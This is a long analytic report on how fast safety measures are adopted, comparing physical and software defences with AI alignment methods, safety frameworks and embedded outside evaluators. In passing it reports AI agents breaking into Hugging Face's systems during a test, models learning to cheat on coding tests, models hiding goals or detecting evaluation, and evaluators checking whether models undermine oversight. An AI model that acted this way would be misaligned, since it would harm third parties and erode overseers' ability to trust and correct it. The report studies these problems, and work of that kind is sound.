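|---|---|---|---|---|
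| Demonstration to first deployment | 2 | 2 | Under 1 to 13 | Under 1 to 9 |
| First deployment to standard practice | 13 | 6 | 3 to 30 | 3 to at least 21 |
| Demonstration to standard practice | 18 | 9 | 4 to 31 | 4.5 to at least 21 |
| Demonstration to mandate | 22 | At least 21 | 1 to 57 | All censored |

Software defences were no faster to reach their first deployment. Someone still had to turn a demonstration into a product, and this took longer for CFI and post-quantum key exchange than for the airbag. Mandates did not come sooner either. The main difference is that most of the software defences became standard without a mandate.

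Software defences took about half as long as physical technologies to go from first deployment to standard practice. With so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance. Pairing each of the seven software defences with each of the eight fully dated physical technologies gives 56 comparisons, and the software defence had the shorter total lag in at most 37 of them (66%). If both groups had the same distribution of lags, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about a third of the time.

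Software has a much clearer advantage in distribution. Stability control was available on about half of American cars by 2015 and will probably take until 2034 to reach 95%, while HTTPS went from half of Chrome's page visits to about 95% in roughly four years. Post-quantum key exchange grew even faster early on, from 1.8% of client traffic in early 2024 to half in October 2025. The steepness of its adoption curve was about 2.3 per year, compared with 0.8 for HTTPS and 0.5 for emergency braking on new vehicle series. If that rate held, post-quantum key exchange would take about two years to go from 10% to 90%, while emergency braking would take almost nine.

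A frontier developer that runs its model on its own servers can expect even faster distribution, since it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to update a browser or equipment. But the dating rule for alignment methods already leaves out the installed base, so a forecaster who also shortened the lag for fast distribution would count the same advantage twice. The lags for HTTPS and post-quantum key exchange may overstate how long a few AI developers would take, because they are measured to half of traffic, a stricter test than adoption by most browser makers.

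Like the physical technologies, all seven defences were successful enough to become well known, so their adoption lags are probably shorter than those of new defences will be. Only four of the 14 techniques that Szekeres and colleagues compared were in use in 2013. Companies have since adopted whole-program ASLR, shadow stacks and versions of CFI, but in forms with lower overhead, and several of the stricter schemes never became standard.

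Without adjusting for the speed of AI, the software record still isn't encouraging for a funder who expects dangerous systems in four years, because even TLS 1.3 took slightly longer than that to become standard. The choice of comparison matters more for a funder who expects them in ten years, because four of the seven software defences became standard within ten years of a working demonstration, compared with two of the eight physical technologies.

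## How quickly alignment methods have been adopted so far

The adoption of earlier alignment methods is the closest comparison available for the next one, though that history is very short. Companies have put several alignment methods into products within about six months of publication, whereas physical and software technologies typically took two years to reach products. But most of these alignment methods came from the company that first deployed them, and such a company can shorten the interval by publishing late.

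### First deployments since 2022

Besides RLHF, seven methods have a first deployment that can be dated at least roughly:

- Constitutional AI has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and then learn from its own judgments of which answers follow them best.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without the separate scoring model that RLHF needs.
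- The instruction hierarchy trains a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above any instructions it comes across in web pages or documents.
- Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before it answers.
- Constitutional classifiers are separate models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot for dangerous content.
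- Interpretability audits examine a model's internal activity before release, for example for signs that it knows it is being tested.
- Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for a bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

| Method | Published by | Published | First deployment | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind | June 2017 | January 2022 (InstructGPT) | 55 |
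| Constitutional AI | Anthropic | December 2022 | March 2023 (Claude) | 3 |
| DPO | Stanford researchers | May 2023 | October to December 2023 (Zephyr, Mixtral) | 5 to 6 |
| Instruction hierarchy | OpenAI | April 2024 | July 2024 (GPT-4o mini) | 3 |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI | December 20, 2024 | December 5, 2024 (o1) | Minus half a month |
| Constitutional classifiers | Anthropic | January 2025 | May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | 4 |
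| Interpretability audits | Anthropic | March 2025 | September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 6 |
| Inoculation prompting | Anthropic and outside researchers | October 2025 | Reportedly by November 2025 (Claude) | About 1 |

The median interval is three and a half months. The deployment dates are commonly cited but still need checking against each model's system card, the document where the developer describes how it trained and tested the model. The date for inoculation prompting is the least certain.

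Two of the intervals could reasonably be longer. The table's interval for interpretability audits starts in March 2025, when Anthropic described a test in which teams of researchers searched a model for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into it. Starting in October 2023, when Anthropic showed that it could pick out meaningful features inside a small language model, would give about two years. For constitutional AI, Anthropic did not publish the principles it used for Claude until May 2023. Counting to that first detailed confirmation would give five months.

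RLHF is the only one of the eight methods that has clearly become standard practice. By the end of 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all described using it in released models. That was about six years after it was published, compared with a median of nine years for the software defences. The other methods have mostly been confirmed at one or two companies, and a company that stops using a method has little reason to announce it. The table therefore covers only first use, and some of the methods in it may no longer be used in the models on sale in late 2026.

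### When the inventor is also the user

OpenAI published deliberative alignment about two weeks after it released the full version of o1, a model trained with it. The measured lag is negative because the dating rule measures from publication, not from when OpenAI got the method working. If a company gets a method working in January, ships a model with it in September and publishes a paper in October, the measured lag is minus one month, although the company took eight months to adopt the method.

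These short intervals are therefore good evidence of how soon a company will ship a method after publishing it. They provide little evidence of how long the company needed after the method first worked, because companies rarely give the date of the first successful internal experiment. An outsider who reads about a new method in a developer's paper should probably assume that the developer is already using it or has decided to.

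RLHF took much longer than the others, even though OpenAI was both an inventor and the first user. Cost is unlikely to have been the main reason. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported that an agent needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and that it learned complex new behaviours with about an hour of a person's time. But in 2017 OpenAI had no language model to sell. It opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, so 36 of the 55 months passed before it had a product that RLHF could have improved. The remaining 19 months are a better guide to how long a company with a product might take.

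The table also leaves out methods that companies invented and then did not use. Two well-known candidates are debate and iterated amplification, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 and which have not been confirmed in production use. If they are still unused, OpenAI and Anthropic have eight in-house cases instead of six, and the median interval rises only from three and a half months to five. The more important change, which the median alone does not show, is that a quarter of the methods would have gone eight years without being adopted.

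Even a method in regular use may not cover the situations where it is needed. According to Anthropic, when it trained its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, to avoid harmful behaviour, nearly all of the training consisted of chats without tools. Yet customers were starting to let Claude use tools to carry out tasks on its own. Anthropic later added tools to the same training exercises and made the instructions more varied. This substantially reduced the model's tendency to misbehave when acting on its own, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. A table of alignment methods would have listed this kind of training as adopted well before Claude 4, without showing that it largely left out tool use, the riskier part of the product.

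### Copying by a second company

Only three methods have a reasonably clear date on which a second company took them up:

| Method | First company | Second company | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI, January 2022 | Anthropic, March 2023 | 14 |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, March 2023 | Google, December 2023 | 9 |
| DPO | Mistral, December 2023 | Meta, April 2024 | 4 |

The median is nine months, but with only three cases, the next one could easily change it. Including Google is also generous, because its report on the first Gemini models described a training recipe only loosely inspired by constitutional AI. The median of the other two cases is also nine months, but this is a coincidence.

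RLHF spread to Anthropic partly through Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, who later helped found the company. Of the six, at least two were at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, so all three companies had someone who knew the method first-hand. Mansfield found that innovations spread more slowly when users need new kinds of knowledge, which these companies already had. The 14 months therefore probably understate how long a company would need to adopt a method that none of its staff had worked on. But Anthropic also had to build a company and a product in that period, which would lengthen the interval.

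Other copies are hard to identify. For example, several developers train their models to rank instructions by who gave them, but they could have arrived at this without OpenAI's paper, since the problem is obvious to anyone who sells a model to businesses. A developer that does copy a rival may change the details and the name, so some copying is probably missing from the public record. A few apparent copies in the record may also be cases where two companies had the same idea independently.

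If there are five frontier developers, at least three have to use a method in most of their current models for it to be standard practice. RLHF reached that point roughly 18 months after its first deployment, when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. It is unclear whether DPO ever did. Mistral, Meta and others described using it in models that anyone can download, but companies that keep their models private have said less about which form of preference training they use.

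### Methods from outside researchers

DPO is the only clear case of an alignment method that outside researchers invented and a frontier developer then used. It appeared in openly released models five to six months after the Stanford paper that introduced it, and Meta used it for Llama 3 after eleven months. Its adoption probably had little to do with safety. DPO offered most of what companies wanted from RLHF with less compute and simpler code, so its alignment tax was negative compared with the method it replaced.

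Inoculation prompting is a mixed case. A 2025 paper on it by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues had eleven authors, including two Anthropic employees and two members of Anthropic's research fellowship. Most of the others were in a training programme for alignment researchers. In the paper's example, a model learns to write code that passes tests by cheating. If the model is told to cheat in its training prompts, it is less likely to cheat later without that instruction. In four settings, the technique reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the abilities the training was meant to teach.

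The method is also cheap to use. According to the full paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), an instruction works better if it strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training, so a developer can compare many instructions on the untrained model and train only with the best ones. If Anthropic did start using the method within a month or so, the low cost and the Anthropic employees among the authors would both help explain the speed. Outside researchers with an expensive method and no contacts at a developer can expect a longer wait.

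A second group published the same idea that month under the same main title. In one of its simpler tests, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The same paper found that models trained this way had still learned the unwanted behaviour, and that prompts similar to the training instruction could bring it out fairly easily, so a developer could adopt the method in full and get less protection than it expected.

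It can also be unclear whether an idea came from outside the company using it. Anthropic reports that it trained Claude on AI-written documents that looked like ordinary pre-training text, and that the resulting improvement in alignment lasted through later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues tested a similar method on a much smaller model. Anthropic may have borrowed the idea, or had it first, or both groups may have drawn on earlier work. The publication dates don't show which, because Anthropic described its training after doing it.

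A funder who pays for research outside the companies needs a forecast for outside methods, and one clean success, DPO, is a very weak basis for it. Researchers publish many alignment papers each year, and probably a large number propose methods that no developer ever used, though nobody has counted them. A forecaster might expect an outside method that saves developers money and effort to be adopted about as quickly as DPO was. There is no clear case on record of developers adopting an outside method that adds expense or work.

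### Three proposals without confirmed use

Some of the best-known alignment ideas are years older than most of the methods above, but no released model is publicly known to rely on them in their original form.

- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers at Berkeley proposed in 2016, treats a person and a machine as partners in a game. Only the person knows the goal, and the machine has to work it out from the person's behaviour while remaining uncertain about it.
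- Debate has two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, on the theory that it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one.
- Iterated amplification lets a person answer a hard question by breaking it into parts and giving these to AI assistants. The developer trains a new model to imitate the combined answer, and then repeats the process with the new model as the assistant.

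If no developer has used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning or the two OpenAI proposals, all three are censored cases, the first after ten years and the other two after about eight. But developers disclose so little about training that the absence of a confirmed use is weak evidence that nobody has tried them. Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute were still researching debate in 2025, so that idea had not been abandoned.

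Excluding these three methods on the grounds that they never really worked would be inconsistent, since RLHF is counted from its 2017 demonstration and debate had a comparable one. In debate's first experiment, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59% of the time, and 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. Iterated amplification solved small algorithmic puzzles.

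RLHF reached products when these methods did not, most plausibly because it solved a problem developers already had. Raw language models were poor at following instructions, and customers noticed. Debate and iterated amplification are meant for questions that people can't judge without help, but for most of the past eight years human raters could judge a chatbot's answers well enough, or a computer could check them automatically. Both methods also cost more, since each training example needs several models or several steps. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the machine needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their goals, and a few paragraphs of chat reveal much less about this than the theory assumes.

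If this explanation is right, developers will become more interested in debate as their models' work gets harder to check, and there are signs that this is happening. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to point out errors in ChatGPT's code, so that human raters would catch more of them, and said it was starting to bring such models into its rating process. This resembles a simple version of debate in which only one side argues. Constitutional AI similarly resembles amplification, because the model helps to supervise its successor. A forecaster who counted OpenAI's critic as debate would get an adoption lag of about six years instead of more than eight.

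Of the four methods in this record published before 2020, one has reached a confirmed deployment, which took more than four years. All seven published since 2022 reached one within about six months. This doesn't establish that adoption has become much faster, since the recent methods are on the list because companies used them, while the older ones include failures that people still remember. A fair comparison would need a list of recent proposals drawn up before anyone knew which would be adopted.

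### Safety frameworks and a withdrawn pledge

Organisational practices are easier to date than training methods because companies announce them, but outsiders may be able to confirm only the announcement. A company can announce a practice and not carry it out, or carry it out with little effect, so each practice needs separate dates for announcement, use and effective use.

Frontier safety frameworks are written policies in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it will have in place before its models reach them. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. If there are five frontier developers, three of the five had frameworks within eight months, which would make frameworks standard practice faster than any physical or software technology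 in the earlier tables. Meta and xAI had published theirs by early 2025. METR listed eight companies with a published policy in February 2025 and twelve that December.

Publishing a policy takes much less work than changing a model, which probably explains most of the speed. Promising to publish one takes even less. In February 2025, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to safety and security plans, about twice as many as METR named. Similarly, by August 2024, 16 companies had agreed to the Biden administration's voluntary commitments, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving a US government institute access to new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

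The Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge to pause development if Anthropic's safeguards fell behind what its models could do. Anthropic dropped the pledge after 29 months, in the third version of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Under that version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

American railroads also withdrew a safety measure when they abandoned their train-stop systems, but they were cutting a maintenance cost they paid every year. Anthropic's pledge cost the company very little until the safeguards fell behind, when keeping it would have become very expensive. Its adoption in 2023 was therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would keep it. Practices that a company has already paid for give forecasters stronger evidence.

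Supporters of the new policy can argue that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and that regular risk reports with outside review are more useful than a promise nobody expects to be kept. Critics can answer that commitments don't constrain a company that rewrites them when they become inconvenient. Either way, counting the companies with published policies misses the change, because METR could list Anthropic as having one both before and after February 2026. A forecaster should therefore date each important commitment in a policy separately.

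The risk reports also give some evidence on effective use. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR's objections included that a staff survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up in research before full automation.

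Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is useful only if the company notices in time that a model has crossed it. Anthropic was clearly using its framework, but the two reviews leave real doubt about how well this part of it worked. They also show a benefit of the new arrangement, since few people could have raised this doubt without outside review.

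### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Their pledges came two months after OpenAI's agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later in September, several large developers signed a White House accord that committed them to independent outside auditors or evaluators.

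A workable version already existed, as with ground proximity warnings in 1974. In October 2025 METR had reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, using non-public documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In early 2026 a METR staff member had also spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. The companies were being asked to extend an existing practice, which is much quicker than inventing one.

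Anthropic began carrying out its pledge after 33 days. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on October 15 that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI took 65 days. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on November 16, it named four evaluators. The main arrangements differ considerably:

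| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
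| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight | Four months, with limits on which staff it can talk to |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

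Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic had first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for its work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

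OpenAI's version drew stronger criticism. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the teams' members and chooses which staff they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

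In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the projects are worthwhile, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. His strongest objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI and recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more.

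That criticism seems right about the pledge, but the arrangements still go further than earlier ones. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under the dating rule, Anthropic has deployed the practice it announced, while OpenAI has deployed a weaker one under the same name.

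Good access does not guarantee that the public learns much. On November 5, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said the assessment had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it should not count as the pledge's first result.

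Embedded evaluation took one to two months to go from pledge to first use at the two companies. Only two of the five developers have begun, so it is not yet standard practice. Nobody can date its effective use yet, and the OpenAI projects are too new to have uncovered much. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project that would finish around the end of 2026 at the earliest, and Apollo's four-month project runs until about March 2027.

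## Adjusting historical lags for the speed of AI development

Software defences took a median of nine years to go from a working demonstration to standard practice. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that a family of AI models lasts six to nine months before a newer one replaces it. At that rate, nine years would cover 12 to 18 generations of models. Almost any forecast for alignment methods therefore has to shorten the historical lags. The fourth premise is that forecasters can work out how much to shorten them.

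### How much adoption lags have shortened

Adoption lags were falling long before AI. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. In a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. Lags fell at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so computers can't have started the trend.

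*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Its summary gives average lags of 50 years for technologies from before 1950 and 15 years for those from after 2000. The 15-year figure doesn't match the paper's table, where the only inventions after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The average lag for everything invented since 1950 is about 16.5 years, so the 15-year figure probably covers a longer period than the summary suggests.

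These lags measure when a technology arrived in a country. Historical records often begin after that date, so the researchers infer it from the way use grows. In simplified form, their model is

log(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D),

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the lag. The constant b is a steady growth rate, and c sets the size of an extra burst of growth after arrival. Ten years after arrival, this extra growth is a tenth of what it was after one year. A country whose use is still slowing down sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently. With steam and motor ships, which Comin and Hobijn date from a patent of 1788, this method gives arrival in the United States in 1813 and in Nigeria in 1959.

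The closest equivalent for alignment methods would be the average time until each frontier developer first used a method, not the time until the method became standard practice or mandatory. More than three-quarters of the WIPO data comes from developing economies, where a lack of roads, power lines or credit often delays adoption. An AI company in California faces few such obstacles, so the long averages are weak evidence of how fast it would adopt an alignment method.

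The trend for rich countries is more relevant. Fink and colleagues found that lags there shortened by about 0.7% for each year later that a technology was invented, a rate that would take about a century to halve them. The eight fully dated physical safety technologies have a median demonstration date in the mid-1960s, so applying this trend over the 60 years since then would cut their median lag from 18 years to 12.

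*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how much they used them. AI developers could similarly be quick to try an alignment method but slow to apply it to most of what their models do.

### Why recent technologies look faster than they are

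For technologies invented since 1990, Fink and colleagues found that lags fell much faster, by 5.7% a year worldwide, which would halve a lag every 12 years. That estimate comes from only three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, which are successive versions of one product. The model gave usable estimates for only 39% of the country records for these networks. Some of those estimates are odd, as at least a tenth of countries appear to have adopted 4G before its launch.

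A bigger problem is that slow technologies enter the data late. Suppose half of all inventions take 5 years to spread and half take 40, and that this never changes. A researcher looking back from 2023 would find an average lag of 22.5 years for inventions from 1900 but only 5 years for inventions from 2009, because the slow half of the 2009 inventions would not have spread yet. Lags would seem to have fallen by more than three-quarters even though nothing had sped up.

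The way researchers choose technologies makes this worse. Comin and Mestieri selected 25 technologies from a database of 104 because they had broad coverage across rich and poor countries, and assumed that these were representative. But a recent technology can have such coverage only if it spread quickly.

The WIPO paper shows how large the effect can be, because it added three energy technologies that were slow to catch on. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years from the first silicon cell in 1954, electric cars 37 years from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and wind power 23 years. The other ten technologies invented since 1950 have an average lag of 11 years, and including the three energy technologies raises the average to 16.5 years.

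Some of the decline is real. Spinning machines from 1779 and steam and motor ships from 1788 took an average of nearly 120 years to reach a country, while technologies from the first quarter of the twentieth century took between 28 and 48 years. The later group had most of a century to spread before the data ended, so missing slow cases probably explain only a small part of the difference. Adoption has become faster over the long run, but the evidence for a sudden acceleration in recent decades is weak.

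### Counting in development cycles

The simplest way to allow for the speed of AI is to measure a lag in development cycles, the time between one generation of a product and the next, instead of years. If carmakers redesign a model about every six years, airbags took four cycles to go from a working system to standard practice. Four AI cycles of six to nine months would take two to three years, which is soon enough for a funder who expects dangerous systems in four years.

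Cycles are likely to matter because makers find it easiest to add a feature when they are redesigning the product anyway. A feature that becomes ready at a random moment waits half a cycle on average, which is three years for a car but only three to four and a half months for an AI model.

The same conversion gives much less sensible answers in other cases. Locomotives last roughly 30 years, so train control became standard in about one replacement cycle, which for an AI model is six to nine months. But the railroads fitted the equipment to existing locomotives, and most of the delay had other causes.

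RLHF doesn't fit the rule either. It became standard practice about six years after publication. Even if each generation of models lasted a whole year, that was six cycles, compared with four for the airbag. A forecaster who converted the airbag's lag into AI cycles in 2017 would have expected RLHF to become standard about two years earlier than it did.

Counting the lag in cycles fails because it shortens every part of the lag by the same factor. A company that releases models ten times as often doesn't necessarily persuade its managers ten times as quickly, and improvements in the models don't make a legislature meet more often.

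### Adjusting each stage separately

A better adjustment divides the lag into stages and gives each one its own speed factor, meaning the number of times faster that stage runs in AI than in the older industry. Five stages cover most of the delays in the past cases:

- Gathering evidence that the method works and does no serious damage to the product.
- Deciding to use it, including any negotiation between companies.
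- Engineering a version that works in a real product.
- Replacing or altering old units.
- Legislating, if the method will not spread without a mandate.

If a stage took time L in the older industry and has speed factor s, the adjusted lag is the sum of L/s over all stages. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical technology that took ten years to spread and needed no law.

| Stage | Years in the older industry | Speed factor | Years for AI |
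|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing old units | 4 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Gathering evidence | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Deciding | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Engineering | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 | | 2.9 |

Because the decision still takes two years, the correct sum is almost six times the half-year lag we would get by dividing the whole ten years by 20, the largest factor. Speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The lag would shorten by a year if companies decided twice as fast, but by only two months if replacement ran 100 times as fast instead of 20.

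If adopting the method also required a law that took four years to pass, with a speed factor of 1 (no faster than the historical pace), the adjusted lag would rise from 2.9 years to 6.9.

Lags measured with the dating rule for alignment methods will shrink less than the lag in the invented example, because the rule leaves out the installed base and so excludes most of the replacement stage, which speeds up most. Without the four years of replacement, the invented lag falls from six years to 2.7, a speed-up of 2.2 times, compared with 3.4 times when replacement is included.

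Real cases are harder to divide, since few histories record when the evidence became good enough or when a company decided. Train control divides clearly at one point, when Congress required it 20 years after the freight railroads' tests. Full operation took another 12 years. If installation had gone ten times as fast but the argument over cost had lasted just as long, the lag would have fallen from 32 years to about 21.

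Adding the stages also assumes that each begins when the previous one ends. But deployment can overlap with approval, as when Chrome turned on post-quantum encryption before the final standard appeared. Where stages overlap, the sum overestimates the total lag. It is still likely to be closer than dividing the whole historical lag by one number, which assumes that debate in Congress speeds up as much as model training.

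### What could make uptake faster

Frequent releases shorten the engineering and replacement stages because a developer doesn't wait long for the next model. Having few developers should shorten negotiation between companies, but it doesn't make each company decide faster. Developers have put several of their own alignment methods into products within about six months of publication, so a company can decide quickly when it invented the method itself.

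AI systems may also take over some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on several safety tests. A further test, which the agents never saw, checked whether the improvement was genuine. On all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on this test.

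Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The researchers covered seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and because the best of about 150 scored methods will have scored well partly by luck. For these reasons Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The agents were still much cheaper, at roughly $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher.

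Most of the models in the experiment had between two and seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. In an early, larger test, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, which brought its scores close to the released model's. But those scores covered only the same ten failures, so they don't show that the two models were equally safe overall.

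If such results hold up, a developer could have agents adapt a rival's published method to its own model and test it within days. This would shorten the evidence and engineering stages. Automated invention would shorten the adoption lag less, because the lag starts only when a method is public, and inventing a method sooner brings both its release and its adoption forward. It could also slow decisions, since a safety team with 150 candidate methods for one failure would have to choose between them.

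Faster research may also be less reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises concerns about tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge badly. One is deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a more capable model, which researchers can't release just to see what happens. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes people notice, so their remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers are likely to miss.

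Bowkis and colleagues also warn that agents with the same training will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors in any two of ten studies have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging the ten is only as informative as averaging 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent studies. A company that treated all ten as independent would be far too confident in the method.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public tests can measure, and these problems are smaller for such failures. The speed factor for evidence is therefore probably high for methods that prevent jailbreaks, but it may be close to 1 for methods meant to stop a capable model from hiding its aims.

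### What is likely to stay slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety was a major reason, because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't catch. One tool for predicting sepsis, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

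"AI as Normal Technology" cautions against mistaking availability for use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

However, this evidence is about organisations that use AI, not the few companies that train it. A hospital has to change its routines and retrain its staff to benefit from a new model, while a developer adds an alignment method to a process it already controls. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it implies no limit on how quickly a developer can change its training. Their argument is more relevant to methods that depend on customers, such as asking a person to approve each risky action by an AI agent. Customers may leave such a feature switched off for years after every developer has built it.

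Laws with fixed dates have a speed factor of 1. Illinois, for example, will require audits of AI developers from 2028. As of late 2026, that is more than a year away, long enough for about two generations of models if each takes six months. If developers speed up, more generations will come out before the audits begin. But a fixed date makes the end of the lag easier to forecast, provided that legislators don't postpone it.

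Outside research is also falling further behind new models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 records of medical research on language models and measured the time between a study's publication and the release of the newest model it named. The average lag rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials, the most rigorous kind of study, had a longer lag, with a median of 21 months.

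Bin Tareaf and colleagues think the delay in trials is due more to the choice of model than to how long trials take. About 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, though this group contained only 22 trials. Researchers could therefore reduce much of the delay by testing newer models, which would be easier than speeding up trials.

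Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found a similar problem across medicine, law, coding, education and science. The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on an index of general capability than the best model available at the time, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Among papers that stated when they ran their tests, the gap was only 3.5 points, so the 10.45-point figure may partly reflect dates that Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate.

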